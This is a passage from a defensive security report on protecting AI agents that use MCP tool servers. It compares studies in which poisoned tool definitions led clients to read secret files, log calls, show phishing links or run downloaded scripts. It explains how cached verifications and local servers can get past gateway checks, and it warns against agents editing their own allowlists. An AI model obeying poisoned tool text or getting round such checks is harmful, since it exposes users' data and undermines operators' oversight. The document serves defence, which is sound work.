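| Changed code | Passes | Nothing to check | Passes | Passes | Passes |

Most of the agent's work continues. The company can't use `search_messages` until someone reads the new sentence, but staff can still send email. `tracker` is unavailable on the laptop with the wrong release until someone restores 1.4.2 or approves 1.4.3.

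The changed code at `notes` passes every check. The call check misses it because a search for "login page" looks the same whoever receives a copy. A similar change to `tracker` would alter the package hash, so the version check would stop it. The version check would not stop the change if the server downloaded its main code while running, as in a case that Shen and colleagues describe, or if the operator approved a harmful release without noticing what was in it.

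A publisher's signature doesn't close that second gap because, as *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (2026) points out, it covers any harmful code along with the rest of the release. The paper also notes that a host usually starts a local server once and keeps it running for the whole session, so the same process receives the inputs of every call. A harmful release of `tracker` could therefore collect customer names from one task and send them out during another.

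### What existing products are placed to stop

*MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) sorts 49 attacks on MCP systems into six layers, from the model to the registry, by the earliest point at which someone could prevent each attack. It also gives each attack a second layer, where a defence could contain the damage if the first defence failed. For a rug pull, the first layer is the registry and approval stage, where a reviewer sees only the tool's metadata and expected behaviour. The second is the host, because the harmful behaviour may appear only when the tool runs.

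They then judged which attacks each of 13 products could reasonably detect, block or limit. Three of the products resemble parts of the arrangement above:

| Product | Registry and supply chain (6 attacks) | Host (13 attacks) | Transport (4 attacks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Scan, a scanner | 83% | 8% | 0% |
| MCP-Gateway, a proxy | 0% | 38% | 50% |
| ToolHive, which deploys and manages servers | 100% | 23% | 0% |

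The percentages come from small counts. MCP-Gateway's 50% means two attacks, and its 38% at the host, the highest score of any product there, means five. ToolHive and MCP-Gateway each cover a layer where the other scores zero, so in theory they complement each other well. That supports running version and origin checks as well as a proxy.

Rostamzadeh and colleagues ran no attacks in this study, but counted a product as covering an attack if its design put it in a position to act. They state that their figures don't measure detection accuracy, so ToolHive's 100% doesn't mean that it stops every supply-chain attack. The paper is also inconsistent about transport. Every product except MCP-Gateway gets 0% in the text, but two of those products get 25% in the table. That error doesn't affect the broader finding that few products protect the host or the transport layer. This finding gives operators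 a reason to ask vendors which of the six checks a product performs, because a "gateway" may perform only one or two.

### Seven clients and four poisoned tools

In November 2025, Huang, Huang and colleagues connected seven clients to a malicious server on an isolated local system and made harmless requests, such as adding two numbers (*Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*, 2026). The server's tools were designed to make the agent read secret files, log the user's other tool calls, show a phishing link, or download and run a script. The researchers rated each of the 28 combinations of client and attack as safe, partial (the attack ran with warnings or limits) or unsafe.

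| Client | Safe | Partial | Unsafe | Checks definitions itself | Shows arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop | 3 | 1 | 0 | No | Partly |
| Cline | 3 | 0 | 1 | Partly | Well |
| Continue | 3 | 1 | 0 | No | Partly |
| Gemini CLI | 3 | 1 | 0 | Partly | Partly |
| Claude Code | 3 | 1 | 0 | No | Partly |
| Langflow | 1 | 3 | 0 | No | Poorly |
| Cursor | 0 | 0 | 4 | No | Poorly |

Cursor 1.6.45 failed against all four attacks. This version came after the July 2025 fix to Cursor's approval of configuration entries, but that fix doesn't cover tool definitions.

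Huang and colleagues' results don't establish their conclusion that the choice of client matters more than the choice of model. Claude Desktop and Continue did as well as any client without checking definitions themselves, and the paper attributes much of this to refusals by the model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Cursor's poor result may come partly from the default mix of models it ran with. Gemini CLI and Claude Code each received a safe rating because they run in a terminal, where the phishing tool couldn't create a clickable link. Cline was rated unsafe for running the remote script when "explicitly instructed", which may show obedience to the user more than weakness against poisoned text.

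The paper's conclusion reports a 0% attack success rate for Claude Desktop, but its results rate the logging attack against Claude Desktop as partly successful. All of these versions are about a year old.

None of the seven clients in the comparison systematically scanned definitions before accepting them, and only Cline displayed all arguments clearly. An operator should therefore assume that the host won't perform the checks described here unless its documentation or a test shows otherwise. The comparison doesn't show how many attacks a fingerprint or an approval step would have prevented, because Huang and colleagues didn't turn any of the six controls on or off.

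### Experiments that switch checks off

The standard way to measure what a check contributes is an ablation, in which researchers remove one part of a system and repeat the test. *ACLE-MCP* (2026) does this for a different kind of control, in which temporary permissions for remote tools depend on verified evidence about the server. Each configuration faced 190 attacks and 30 harmless requests. The complete design blocked all 190 attacks. Without the check that ties a permission to the client it was issued to, attackers could reuse stolen tokens and move permissions between clients. All the harmless requests succeeded in every configuration, but with only 30 of them, the true rate of wrongful refusals could still be close to 10%.

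The most relevant result for a gateway is that reusing a recent verification to save work can let attacks through. When the system reused verifications for up to half a second, it blocked only 60% of the attacks that changed something between the check and the call. When it reused them for up to five seconds, it blocked none. The exact figures presumably depend on how quickly the simulated attacks moved, but any gateway that caches a tool list or an approval has the same weakness.

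Measurements of the six controls themselves are narrower. The comparison of hashing methods in the section on fingerprints measured detection, not a reduction in successful attacks. ProbeID reduced the number of affected tasks in its trial, but it isn't one of the six controls.

The rest of the case for these controls rests on argument rather than measurement. Shen and colleagues, for example, recommend storing hashes of approved definitions, signing them and pinning versions, because a client that does none of this can't detect tampering. The argument for hashes is nearly as good as a measurement, since any change in the hashed text will almost certainly change the hash. The same is true of exact versions and allowlists, provided that the software enforces them. The argument for approval is much weaker, because approval works only if a person reads the definition and recognises the danger,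 which software can't guarantee.

An operator can run a small ablation on its own gateway by replaying the six events with a harmless test server, first with all five pre-call checks on and then with each one switched off in turn. That makes 36 runs, few enough for an afternoon. With the name check off, the gateway should still quarantine `write_file` as a new tool, so the reserved list mainly protects against a careless approval. With the version check off, a `tracker` release that changes only code should get through. If the results differ from these, the gateway probably isn't working as configured. The operator should also replay a few harmless changes, such as reordered keys, to find out how often the checks block legitimate work.

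### Official and professional guidance

Government advice matches much of this list. The broadest document, the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), covers AI agents in general. The Centre published it jointly with agencies from Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US. The two American agencies were CISA, which announced the document on 1 May (CISA, 2026), and the NSA, which released its guidance on MCP itself later that month.

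The main professional list is the MCP Top 10 from OWASP, a nonprofit known for its rankings of software security risks. It was still in beta in November 2026. It lists ten risks, including tool poisoning, tampering with dependencies, missing audit records and unapproved "shadow" servers. LatticeFlow AI, a company that sells AI assessments, publishes a version that adds controls for each risk.

| Guidance | Servers and tools | Versions and origin | Records |
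|---|---|---|---|
| Six agencies | Trusted registries and lists of approved tools | A software bill of materials, which lists a program's components | Logs of tool use that people can read |
| NSA | An inventory and an internal registry | Versions, patch history and supported projects | A traceable sequence of actions, with detection of anomalies |
| OWASP, with LatticeFlow AI's controls | Shadow servers as a named risk | Signed components, and versions pinned to hashes | Detailed logs of tool calls, in a form that nobody can alter |

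The entries for the six agencies come from a summary by the technology publication TechInformed. The law firm Reed Smith reads the joint guidance to mean that an organisation should use only components on its approved list, as an allowlist would require. The firm also lists a ban on agents changing their own privileges. For our example company, that means the agent's `write_file` tool must not be able to edit the gateway's allowlist or approval records.

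The NSA warns that users are often unaware of changes made after approval. According to a summary by Cyber Compliance Watch, OWASP's February 2026 guide for server developers requires cryptographic signatures to protect against rug pulls and tool poisoning. An operator can't impose this requirement on `mail` or `notes`, so a local fingerprint is still necessary.

Name collisions get less attention and appear in none of OWASP's ten headings. The NSA describes a serious form in which software automatically looks up a tool's name in public registries or local modules, and an attacker who publishes a matching name gets harmful code loaded. The NSA also notes that clients often have no way to specify a unique tool identifier. An operator working only from the Top 10 could easily leave out both namespacing and the reserved list.

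Agreement between these documents is weak evidence. The NSA co-wrote one of the two government publications and wrote the other, and all the documents draw on the same few demonstrations. The NSA's own publication, for example, uses Invariant Labs' WhatsApp attack. The documents are more useful as a list of what an auditor or a large customer is likely to ask about.

### Local servers outside the gateway

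A gateway can check only the traffic that passes through it. If a developer adds a local server to Cursor's configuration file, Cursor starts the server and exchanges messages with it on the same laptop, so a gateway on the company's network receives none of them. NHI Management Group, which publishes on the identities of machines and AI systems, warns that local servers can have full access to a computer's files without central oversight. Microsoft's *MCP09*, its guidance on shadow servers, treats runtime security as insufficient and adds governance, discovery and containment.

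The gap may be large. TechInformed cites a Cloud Security Alliance survey, published in April 2026, in which 82% of enterprises had AI agents in their systems that they hadn't known about. A security vendor commissioned the survey, and it counted agents rather than tool servers, but a company that doesn't know about an agent can't have routed that agent's servers through a gateway.

This objection is correct about a gateway that exists only on the network, but an operator can also route local servers through a gateway. The gateway can run as a program on each laptop and start `tracker` itself, so that the host's configuration lists only the gateway. Administrators then lock that configuration where the host allows it. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* identifies three ways entries can appear without anyone typing them: special links, imported settings and automatic discovery. It recommends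 explicit approval for each, because they effectively decide which servers the client trusts.

Someone can still install a second host that ignores these controls. Keeping credentials only at the gateway limits what that host can reach, but it doesn't stop servers that need no credential, such as one that reads local files. For those, the company depends on controls on the laptop, which can restrict which programs run and report any that aren't in the inventory. Calls to the agent's built-in shell also bypass the gateway, so the host has to check them.

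Putting everything behind a gateway creates a new risk, because one program then holds every credential and handles every message. An attacker who controls it can approve any tool. The gateway itself therefore needs an exact version, an owner and a second person to review changes to its rules.

### Measures for what the checks can't catch

Narrow credentials limit what changed code can reach. The NSA cites GitHub's MCP server, to which users granted blanket access. Malicious or compromised tools could read private repositories and publish the contents in public ones. A credential for one repository would have confined the damage to that repository. Narrow credentials help less when the service itself stores the data. The provider of `notes` can read everything that staff keep there, whatever permissions the agent's credential has, so the company's main control is to limit what the agent sends.

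Sandboxing limits what a local server can do to the machine. Huang and colleagues recommend containers with restricted file access, a short list of permitted network addresses, and limits on memory and processing. Under these restrictions, `tracker` would have access only to its own folder and the issue tracker's address. The February OWASP guide recommends isolating sessions in containers. Starting a fresh copy of `tracker` for each task would also reduce how much data one process can accumulate. Huang and colleagues assessed their clients' sandboxing from documentation and didn't test it, so their paper doesn't measure its effect. A list of permitted addresses also doesn't block harmful traffic to an approved address, as postmark-mcp showed.

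Checks on calls and results examine the data itself. The host or gateway can refuse an email to an address outside the company's customer list, block an argument that contains a private key, or require a person to confirm a payment. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* describes two research systems, CaMeL and FIDES, that do this more generally. They label each tool's reply according to its source and the inputs to the call, then prevent labelled data from reaching tools that aren't cleared for it. If `tracker` returned customer names, such a system could keep them out of a search in `notes`.

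However, the labels mostly reflect the current call. A server that kept customer names from an earlier request could put them into its reply to a later, harmless one, and the label might not show it. Restarting the server between tasks would help too, as long as the server can't store data elsewhere.

When prevention fails, the company needs logs to find out what happened. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* recommends that servers record every call with its full arguments. The operator should keep its own copy at the gateway, because a malicious provider controls the server's log. Full arguments will include customer data and sometimes passwords, so the company should restrict access to the log more tightly than access to the tools it describes, and set a date for deleting it.
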